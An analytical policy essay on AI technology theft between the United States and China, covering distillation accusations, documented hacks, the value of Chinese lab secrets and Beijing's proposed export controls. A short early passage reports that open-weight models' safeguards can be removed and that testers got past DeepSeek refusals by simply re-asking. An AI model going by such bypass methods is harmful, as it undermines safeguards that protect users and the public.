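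Investors seem to have thought that a strong new Chinese model mainly threatened other Chinese labs. If American spies stole and published a Chinese lab's secret, that lab could likewise lose ground mainly to its Chinese rivals. The best American labs might ignore the secret while competitors in Beijing and Shanghai copied it within weeks.

That would hurt the company more than it would hurt China. A customer who moves from Z.ai to Moonshot stays with a Chinese supplier, and Chinese industry as a whole might benefit from sharing the method. Beijing would lose more if the secret helped foreign companies win the overseas customers on whom Chinese labs increasingly depend. China's l, the government's loss in the formal model, could therefore be well below the sum of Chinese companies' losses.

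### What rivals can learn from public weights

Open release also exposes a model to scrutiny that closed labs largely avoid. Anyone who downloads the weights can search for flaws on their own machines, as often as they like, without the developer knowing. People can probe a closed model through its API, but the provider can watch for suspicious requests, ban accounts and fix weaknesses.

A developer loses those powers permanently when it publishes the weights. UK AISI explains that users can remove a published model's safeguards and can often easily reverse its training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers just asked again a few times. If somebody finds a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot update the copies others already have.

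Companies use some of those copies for important work. BOE, a large Chinese display-panel maker, has built a model for its factories on Chinese open-weight models, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026). A hidden weakness in a widely used model could spread to many such systems, including those of American companies that build on Chinese weights.

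This exposure gives China no reason to refrain from theft, because American agencies can study the weights whether or not China steals. The agencies could threaten to exploit a flaw, but that would be sabotage, not retaliation in kind.

### What a weight release leaves out

Investors still value developers that give their models away. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026. But not all of that value lies in secrets that someone could steal. Graylin and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's valuation to its reputation as a national champion and the expectation of state support.

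Chinese developers usually keep their training data private. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, says that most models described as open come with only their weights. Alibaba has said that it trained one large model, Qwen3-Max, on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but a competitor cannot learn from that figure which texts to collect or throw out. American labs have huge collections of their own, so they would probably learn more from how a Chinese lab selected its data than from the data itself. A record of the data could also embarrass a lab, for example by showing that it had used answers from American models without permission.

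Chinese labs keep fewer of their training methods secret than closed American labs do. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot released K3 with a technical report and key parts of its training software. DeepSeek popularised an efficient way of running only part of a large model for each word, and developers in other countries, including Thinking Machines, used public information to adopt its design. Most of what Chinese labs still keep secret is know-how, which could save a competitor months.

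Reinforcement learning environments may be the most useful thing Chinese developers still keep secret. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score, and software adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. An environment is the setting in which the model practises, such as a copy of a software project with a bug to fix and a program that checks the repair. Developers have to build many of these environments and make sure that a model cannot score well by cheating.

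Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more of this training, in hundreds of subject areas. On the company's own test of long coding tasks, the score rose from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. The environments don't account for all of the gain, since Moonshot also used far more computing power and, according to 问舟, changed part of the model's design. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro gets the trained model but not the environments. Even though Chinese models lag behind American ones, stolen environments would still have some value to an American lab, which could use them to train a model that was already better than Kimi.

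Serving systems, the machines and software that answer customers' requests, matter commercially but offer less to a thief. After launching K3, Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the data-centre capacity to meet demand, which a spy could not copy. Some of the software is also public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page includes instructions for running the model with vLLM, a free program.

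China's chip designs are secret, but American chip companies are ahead. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that the AI chips made by Huawei, China's main supplier, were about two generations behind the best international ones. Huawei compensates by linking as many as 8,192 of its chips into a single system. American engineers might learn from how it does this, but they have less need to because their own chips are stronger. American officials might be more interested in how Chinese labs get foreign chips. Graylin and colleagues say that the labs still train their best models largely on advanced foreign hardware, which they access through partners outside China. Records of those arrangements could help Washington tighten its export controls, so the labs have a strong reason to protect them.

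Some of the most valuable data belongs to hospitals and manufacturers. One company at the Shanghai conference described free access to records covering about 300 million patients a year and more than 4,000 kinds of test. Luong argues that data from Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots could become an advantage that American companies cannot easily reproduce. Beijing treats data as an economic resource and lets companies record it as an asset in their accounts. AI labs also hold customers' questions and files, and losing these would damage the labs' reputation abroad even if no competitor could use the data.

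The claim that China has nothing to steal is therefore true for some assets and false for others.

| Asset | Would American labs gain from theft? | Would China lose from theft? | Is there nothing to steal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | No | No | True |
| Weights due for release within days | Hardly | Hardly | Nearly true |
| Models kept closed | A little, though spies might gain more | Yes | False |
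| Training data | Somewhat | Yes | False |
| Training methods and code | Somewhat, where unpublished | Yes, where unpublished | Partly true |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Yes | Yes | False |
| Serving software | A little | A little | Mostly true |
| Chip designs | A little | Yes | False |
| Customer, patient and factory data | In some fields | Yes | False |

These ratings are judgements, since no company publishes the value of its secrets. By these ratings, China has a fair amount to lose, but much of it would be of little use to American AI labs, and some belongs to companies outside the AI industry. To punish a theft of American weights, Washington might have to steal from a hospital or a chip company, which Beijing could see as a new attack rather than a proportionate reply.

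## What each side has taken from the other

Most of the public evidence on AI copying between the two countries concerns distillation. American labs and officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale through false accounts. Chinese officials deny this and accuse American spies of breaking into Chinese technology companies. American companies also take a great deal from Chinese labs, but with permission, by downloading models the labs have published.

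### What the American labs disclosed

Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a congressional committee a memo on the subject. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party routers, which hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically. The Reuters article gives no count of accounts or exchanges. Google cited an attack that month involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

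Anthropic reported on February 23 that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought | Evidence Anthropic gave for naming the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | Request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using a computer | Request data matching senior employees' public profiles |
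| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using software tools | Request data, and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek asked Claude for more than plain answers. In some requests, it had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which gives a student model worked solutions to learn from. In others, it had Claude grade answers so it could use the grades as scores in reinforcement learning. Anthropic also found that DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer users away from censored topics.

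Anthropic's largest complaint came in a letter to two senators dated June 10, 2026. The Standard reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but if every account stayed active throughout, each averaged about 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily send. Anthropic says it recognises distillation by looking across accounts for many similar requests aimed at the same narrow ability.

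Fedasiuk (2026), a former State Department adviser, points out in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that almost all of this evidence comes from the accusers' own records, and wants an independent body to verify such claims before Washington punishes anyone. Chinese demand for American models also makes the traffic hard to attribute. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab on Chinese resellers that offer access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. A false account in China could therefore belong to an ordinary programmer who wants cheap access. Anthropic's claim to have traced requests to particular researchers is stronger evidence than the number of accounts,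 though outsiders cannot check either.

### The White House memo and the September advisory

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent government departments a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He conceded that models made this way do not match the original's full performance, Asia Times reports. The State Department then sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, according to TechRadar.

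If Anthropic's dates are right, the Alibaba campaign began the day before the memorandum and continued for six weeks after it. The public accusation evidently did not deter the operators.

The accusations grew more specific after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. Fedasiuk recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, and that Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being caught. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output. It could be better evidence than account records, because outsiders could look for it in published Chinese models. But a watermark alone wouldn't prove deliberate copying, since a developer can also pick up American models' answers by collecting text from the internet.

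On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named StepFun and the five other Chinese AI developers discussed above. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* list the allegations against each company.

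| Company | Alleged period | American models | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Reasoning, legal work and agents for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini | Coding and mathematics for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Customer service and agents for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Unspecified | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and reinforcement learning data for M2 |
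| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 | Coding and agents for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Step-by-step reasoning |

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models. Federal agencies also said that companies got around restrictions by sending requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying information, and by switching automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

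Some of the advisory repeats what Anthropic had already published, including a claim that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The agencies may have confirmed the labs' findings with their own intelligence, but readers can't tell how much of the advisory is independent. The DeepSeek entry also has a problem with dates. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, but several of the American models it allegedly distilled, such as GPT-5, came out later in 2025. Those models could have helped train updated versions of V3 and R1, but not the originals that made DeepSeek famous.

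The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered no direct evidence that Beijing directed or coordinated the campaigns. The 2015 pledge barred each government from conducting or knowingly supporting theft. A government that knows about a company's conduct but does nothing has not clearly broken that pledge.

### China's reply

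Chinese officials have both denied the charge and defended the practice. A statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, issued after the launch of Kimi K3, rejects the American accusations as baseless and claims that many American companies have distilled Chinese models for their own research. The spokesperson argues that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. That argument is weak if MiniMax could redirect its requests within a day, because a developer can add new training data late in a model's development.

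Chinese officials seem to have been more accommodating in private. American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A US official said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

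Chinese researchers' own papers describe using OpenAI's models to train Chinese ones, which makes a flat denial hard to sustain. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

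The papers show that distilling American models was an ordinary research method in China, and researchers would hardly have published this work if they thought it shameful. The papers do not show that anyone used false accounts, and the work was on a far smaller scale than the millions of exchanges that Anthropic counted. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general, to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distill American models.

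The law is less clear than the word "theft" suggests. Fedasiuk explains that American copyright requires a human author, so it does not cover a model's outputs. He thinks trade secret law fits better, because a company that collects millions of answers can reconstruct behaviour that no single customer sees. Using false identities may also break American laws against fraud and computer misuse. American labs have a weaker moral case because they face lawsuits over their own use of other people's work. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one over pirated books.

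### How much distillation explains

How much China gains from distillation matters because that gain is part of what it would give up under a no-theft understanding. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In the September advisory, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

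Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, doubts that distillation is the primary factor in Chinese progress. Toner heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She explains that distillation mostly supplies training data, which is only one ingredient of a model. Fedasiuk attributes DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. He expects that stopping the distillation campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not halt it.

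The counts of exchanges do not show how much distillation helped the Chinese labs. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, but that is still about 30 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers started with. A small set of well-chosen answers to hard problems might help a lab more than millions of routine ones, and DeepSeek may have taken more from other providers. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the distilled data and comparing the results. Only the Chinese labs could easily do this, and they have no reason to publish what they find.

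Toner and Fedasiuk's view seems more likely than Washington's, because a company does not learn how to design a model, run thousands of chips together or build its own training environments by copying answers. But distillation could still save a lab months on some abilities. The best open models are only about three months behind on Raschka's index, so that saving would matter a great deal.

### Stolen secrets and weights

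Much less outright theft has been documented. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing confidential information from the company in 2022 and 2023. Much of it concerned Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs. Prosecutors had charged Ding in 2024 with copying more than 500 files while secretly working for Chinese companies. Toner describes the conviction as the first on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, an American law against stealing trade secrets.

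The case shows that one employee could remove a large amount of secret material from a rich and technically skilled company, but not that the Chinese government sent him. Chip designs are less useful to a thief than they might appear. Toner notes that few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a single Taiwanese company runs most of them.

Toner lists two other thefts but does not attribute either to China. In 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In the spring of 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs.

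None of these thefts involved the weights of a frontier model, and no government or lab appears to have publicly established that a state has stolen any. The closest incidents involved access to a model. Fedasiuk reports that hobbyists on Discord, a chat service, got into Anthropic's most restricted model before its public release. They could apparently use the model, which is different from having a copy of its weights. A leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, and Toner considers them difficult but possible to steal.

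Research secrets are much easier to carry. According to Toner, an important one may fit into a single sentence, and researchers often take them along when they change jobs. A Chinese lab could learn a valuable method by hiring someone from an American lab, and the two companies might disagree about whether that person had stolen anything. A no-theft agreement probably could not cover this, because engineers cannot unlearn the methods they know.

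### Chinese claims of American hacking

China's complaints mostly concern hacking by American intelligence agencies. The best-documented case involves Huawei. In March 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. *Der Spiegel* added that the agency had obtained the source code of some Huawei products. The NSA wanted to learn about the company's ties to the Chinese military and to spy on its customers through its equipment. American officials replied that they did not pass such information to American companies. China's Ministry of State Security repeated the accusation in 2023.

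More recent claims rest on weaker public evidence. In December 2024 CNCERT, China's national centre for responding to computer attacks, blamed a suspected American intelligence agency for two intrusions. In one, the attackers allegedly used a software update system to infect more than 270 computers at an institute that designs advanced materials. In the other, they allegedly broke into the mail server of a large energy and data company and then into more than 30 other devices. CNCERT said the attackers stole trade secrets in both cases but did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot ask them what happened.

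Attackers also flooded DeepSeek's service with traffic in January 2025. Chinese state media reported that the traffic came from American internet addresses, but attackers routinely send traffic through computers in other countries. This kind of attack disrupts a service without taking anything from it.

The Huawei documents came from the NSA, so they are better evidence than either government's usual accusations. They show that American spies have taken secrets from a Chinese technology company, which weakens the claim that China has nothing to fear from American theft. However, the spying was for intelligence, which the 2015 pledge did not prohibit. There is much less evidence that the United States has stolen Chinese technology to help an American company compete.

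### American use of Chinese models

American companies can take much of what Chinese AI labs make without stealing it. FDD names Airbnb among the major American firms that have switched to Chinese open models for customer support and developing their own software. Fedasiuk says software engineers in San Francisco use Chinese models to write code, sometimes without telling their customers. Much of the appeal is the models' low cost and the freedom to adapt them.

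In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Its experts identified about 300 such subjects, and the company assembled 40,000 prompts in several languages for the training. DeepSeek's censorship was a defect for American customers, and Perplexity could correct it because it had the weights and a licence to change them. Perplexity then published the new weights, so DeepSeek could have studied the changes too.

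Nobody seems to have a good count of how many American companies do this. Fedasiuk writes that Chinese open models handle most of the world's AI work, but cites no source. *State of AI* (2025), a study by the model marketplace OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that these models handled about 13 percent of the text processed on the marketplace over a year, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. Those figures are a year old and cover customers around the world. China's Ministry of Commerce says that nearly 200 American startups urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models, which suggests wide use but does not measure it.

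Scientific papers offer a more careful but indirect measure. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles with software to identify the language models researchers had actually used. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 22 percent used Alibaba's Qwen. After adjusting for research field and other differences, Dunivin estimated that Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1 percent of papers with Chinese institutional affiliations and 9.2 percent of those with no visible link to China. The second group includes researchers in many countries, and academics may choose differently from companies. Still, the estimate shows that a substantial number of researchers with no obvious national reason to choose Chinese models use them.

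The ministry's claim that American companies distill Chinese models may well be true, but it is a weak countercharge because DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows people to train other models on R1's output.

### What restraint would cost each side

If both countries promised not to steal each other's AI, China would lose a useful source of training data and gain very little from the American promise. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese lab that stopped using false accounts and resellers would have no lawful way to query Claude directly. American companies would continue to download Qwen and Kimi.

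An American promise would be worth more if it covered the secrets that Chinese companies do keep. Beijing would presumably value an assurance that the NSA would not hack Huawei, or DeepSeek's servers before a model release. But Washington would be reluctant to give one, since it regards such spying as a matter of national security.

### Thefts that nobody reports

This record includes only what people have discovered and chosen to publish. Distillation is probably overrepresented, because it leaves traces that the theft of a weight file may not. Even when a company discovers a theft, it may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers or investors. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI became public only in 2024, when a newspaper reported it.

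No state is publicly known to have stolen frontier weights. States may not have tried, or labs may have stopped them. Spies may also have succeeded without anyone noticing, or the victims and their governments may have noticed and kept it secret. Which of these is true matters a great deal for a no-theft understanding. If China has never tried, it may already have some reason for restraint, but if it has succeeded in secret, American labs have less exclusivity left to protect than they think.

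The public record also probably understates American theft relative to Chinese theft. American labs publish their complaints, and American prosecutors must present evidence in open court. Chinese labs are less free to embarrass their government by admitting a breach, and the United States keeps its own successful operations secret. The public learned of the Huawei intrusion because an insider leaked the documents. If American agencies are already stealing secrets from Chinese AI labs, China has more to gain from mutual restraint than is apparent from the public record, as long as Beijing knows about the theft and believes Washington would stop.

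## Beijing's controls on the export of AI technology

The leverage Washington gains from being able to steal Chinese AI technology depends on how much Beijing would mind the theft. Washington has to infer this from Beijing's actions. A government that gives up money to keep a technology at home probably places some value on being its only holder. During 2026, Chinese officials cancelled the sale of an AI company to an American buyer and proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. But these measures govern what Chinese companies sell or give away, so they are indirect evidence of how much China fears theft.

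### The sale of Manus

Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision), attracted wide attention in spring 2025. 荣 (2026) recounts what followed in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Within two weeks, several Chinese agencies began a joint investigation, and in April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

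The Fudan Development Institute, a Shanghai think tank, said a company that sheds its Chinese origins in Singapore before selling itself to an American giant is like someone taking a bath before going abroad.

Of everything Beijing did in 2026, stopping Meta from buying Manus is the best evidence that it values exclusivity in AI, because it did so despite the harm to Chinese founders. The owners of Manus lost a sale worth at least $2 billion, and other founders learned that they might not be able to sell to Americans either. But a sale transfers much more than a theft does. Meta would have acquired the engineers, the customers and the right to stop others from using the technology, whereas a spy makes a copy and leaves the company in business. Beijing might therefore have minded a stolen copy of the code much less. It may also have acted mainly to discourage other start-ups from moving to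 Singapore.

### Talks with the AI companies

The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from July 8, describes a month of meetings between Chinese officials and technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and officials from the planning agency attended. Reuters relied on three unnamed people who knew about the discussions. Neither the government bodies nor the companies answered its questions.

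The participants discussed limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of the sources said the limits could cover both closed and more open models, but that officials were still debating the scope and might apply the limits only to future models. One source said officials had also considered restricting who could fund AI start-ups and treating anyone who stole or leaked a company's secret AI technology as a national security offender. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from later in July that the ministry was also consulting chip companies.

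The reported discussion of a new offence is the most direct sign that Beijing thinks Chinese labs hold secrets worth protecting, but the report relies on one person's account. That account also groups theft with leaks, so an engineer who took training code from one Chinese lab to another might commit the offence without any foreigner taking part. The threat of prison could deter that engineer, but it would do little to deter an American hacker working from Maryland, just as American charges had little effect on Chinese army officers who stayed in China.

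Some of the worry in Beijing was about American models more than Chinese ones. Two of Reuters' sources said officials feared that Washington would use Mythos, an Anthropic model designed for security specialists, to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. Washington had also just barred foreigners from Mythos and its sister model Fable, which may have made controls on Chinese models seem more natural to Chinese officials.

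The Straits Times also reported that China had expanded travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies. Such curbs suit research secrets better than most controls do, because a valuable method can be simple enough to state in a sentence, and a researcher can remember it and take it abroad. The curbs hinder both foreign recruiters and spies, so it is hard to tell which worries Beijing more.

Measures like these can both strengthen and weaken deterrence. A government that confines its engineers and threatens leakers with prison shows that it cares about its secrets, whereas Schelling's king could not prove that he loved the daughter he sent away. But the same measures make the secrets harder to steal, and if they worked perfectly, American spies could not credibly threaten to steal them.

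### Xi's support for openness

On July 17, nine days after the Reuters story, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage open source, openness, cooperation and sharing. The following Monday, an industry ministry official announced that global downloads of Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The number of users may be lower, since one company's servers may download the same file many times. Still, the announcement suggests that at least one ministry sees the spread of Chinese models as an achievement rather than a loss.

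Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who thought Xi had settled the question. Openness was the first of Xi's four views on AI, but the second called for awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 national plan, when hardly anyone was thinking about large language models. Webster concludes that the government wants both open models and control, knows that the two can conflict, and has not decided how to balance them.

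Webster also argues that because the government could have stopped any Chinese lab from publishing its weights, it evidently did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models help Chinese companies find customers and may win China some goodwill abroad. They also put pressure on American labs' high prices, which may please leaders who resent American chip controls.

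Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end this policy. Chinese internet users have to pass several identity checks, and the most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason to end the policy, since attackers could use a published Chinese model against China's networks. But in July 2026, the best Chinese open models were still well behind American ones at hacking.

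### What Announcement No. 48 proposes

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and 17 concern biomedicine and solar power. Companies can apply for a licence to export restricted technologies, but not banned ones.

Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, and 荣's article explain many of the AI items.

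| AI technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Banned |
| Models trained on China's "important data" | Restricted |
| Core technology of models with at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten rank | Restricted |
| High-performance agents mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Banned |
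| Other high-performance agents | Restricted |
| AI that writes and mutates malicious software | Banned |
| AI that helps find weaknesses in software | Restricted |
| Design of advanced AI chips | Restricted |
| Technology for linking and running clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips | Restricted |

Chinese law classes the most sensitive data, on matters such as national security, as core data and the next most sensitive as important data. The rules on both apply to models of any size.

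A model is restricted if it meets any one of the three thresholds. Training operations are the individual calculations that computers perform during training. A common rule of thumb estimates their total as six times the number of tokens in the training data times the number of parameters the model uses for each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, and trains on 36 trillion tokens, the figure Alibaba gave for Qwen3-Max. It would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a tenth of the training-operations threshold, but its size alone would make it restricted. Since many Chinese labs build models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the parameter threshold may cover models that fall below the training-operations threshold.

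A top-ten rank is less stable, because a model can lose it if enough rivals release better ones. This may be deliberate, since the commerce ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated.

The exemptions greatly weaken these controls. The controls do not cover technology that is already public, whether through open release or an academic paper. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry explains that companies publishing AI technology as open source would receive automatic licences, letting them export almost as soon as they reported it. Chinese companies would get the same treatment for running their own data centres abroad, having foreign factories make their chips and doing joint research with overseas resources.

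Services are exempt too. A company can offer a restricted model to foreigners through an API, a website or an app, because the ministry counts this as an export only if the technology itself moves from China to another country. Installing the model on a foreign customer's servers would count. Finished products are generally exempt as well (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026), so Huawei could sell an AI chip abroad but would need a licence to sell a restricted design there.

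American labs complain that Chinese companies distill their models through APIs. Because Beijing's export controls exempt services, an American company could do the same to a restricted Chinese model without anyone applying for a licence. The exemption suggests that Beijing either does not regard this as a serious loss or thinks the income from foreign customers is worth it.

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. From October 16 until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before exporting any listed technology, including exports they have begun but not finished. The requirement applies when a company sells technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, as Manus would have done. The company must state the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. The ministries took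 public comments until November 15 and can change the draft's thresholds and exemptions in the final catalogue.

### Applying the thresholds to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, eight days after registration began, and the weights were online by November 5. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 percent above the size threshold. It ranked thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, so it might not count as a top-ten model, but meeting one threshold is enough.

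If the draft had already been in force, Moonshot would have needed a licence to publish the weights and would have received one automatically. Once the weights were public, the controls would no longer have applied to them. The controls would presumably still have covered the core technology that Moonshot kept to itself, such as unpublished training code, and Moonshot would have needed an ordinary licence to sell it to an American company. The state's controls would thus roughly match the labs' own practice of releasing the weights while keeping much of the technology used to produce them.

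Registration does not seem to have slowed Moonshot down. The company released the weights of K3.1 Pro 12 days after launch, compared with 11 days for K3 in July, before registration was required.

荣 applied the draft to four other models and found little effect on the open ones. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but their open versions qualify for the exemption for public technology. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, meets only the top-ten test, and its weights are also public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so the exemption does not cover it. The thresholds therefore matter most for models that companies already keep private.

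### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

Yuyuan Tantian posted on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered successfully and had gone ahead with open release and overseas licensing. If so, the process took no more than six days. ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a translation in which the two companies "obtained" the rights to do this. That word makes registration sound like a permit, but the Chinese wording is closer to completing a formality, and the announcement requests information from companies without describing any approval.

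Neither company immediately replied when Reuters asked about the post, and the people running an account close to the state broadcaster have an interest in making the new system look painless. But the claim fits what happened to Moonshot a few days later.

The companies also seem to have had some influence on the rules. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept adjusting the AI items after an early draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed something much stricter, according to a summary of their discussion that Reuters found in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. They suggested a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced technology, and a ban on public release, or on any use outside China, for the most sensitive frontier models.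 Labs that depend on foreign attention had good reason to argue against such strict controls, and the October rules on open models include nothing that severe.

### A hostage or a switch

China might have decided that it gives away too much technology and begun to keep some of it secret again, which would give it more to lose from American theft. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the export-control catalogue needed updating partly to stop core technologies from leaving the country. 荣 describes the catalogue as a bargaining chip for international talks on governing AI.

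Most of what the draft would restrict was already secret. Chinese companies would not have published agents built for the army, models trained on state secrets or designs for advanced chips anyway. In the earlier numerical example, open release cut China's potential loss from theft from 12 to 2.4, but China would refrain from stealing only if that loss were at least 11.1. Controls that still allow companies to release weights would hardly change the 2.4. Even if Beijing blocked enough releases to reverse half of the reduction, the potential loss would be only 7.2, and China would still gain by stealing.

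More likely, Beijing wants the option of restricting open models later. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, argues that China is not shutting off the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can. Although the licence is automatic, the ministry could stop granting it automatically. In the meantime, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) observes, companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad while officials learn more about what leaves the country. The releases since October 16 fit this account better than a retreat into secrecy.

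Beijing's power to stop future releases of Chinese models gives it leverage over the companies and countries that have built on those models and expect the next version. Chinese secrets that American spies could steal would instead give Washington leverage over Beijing.

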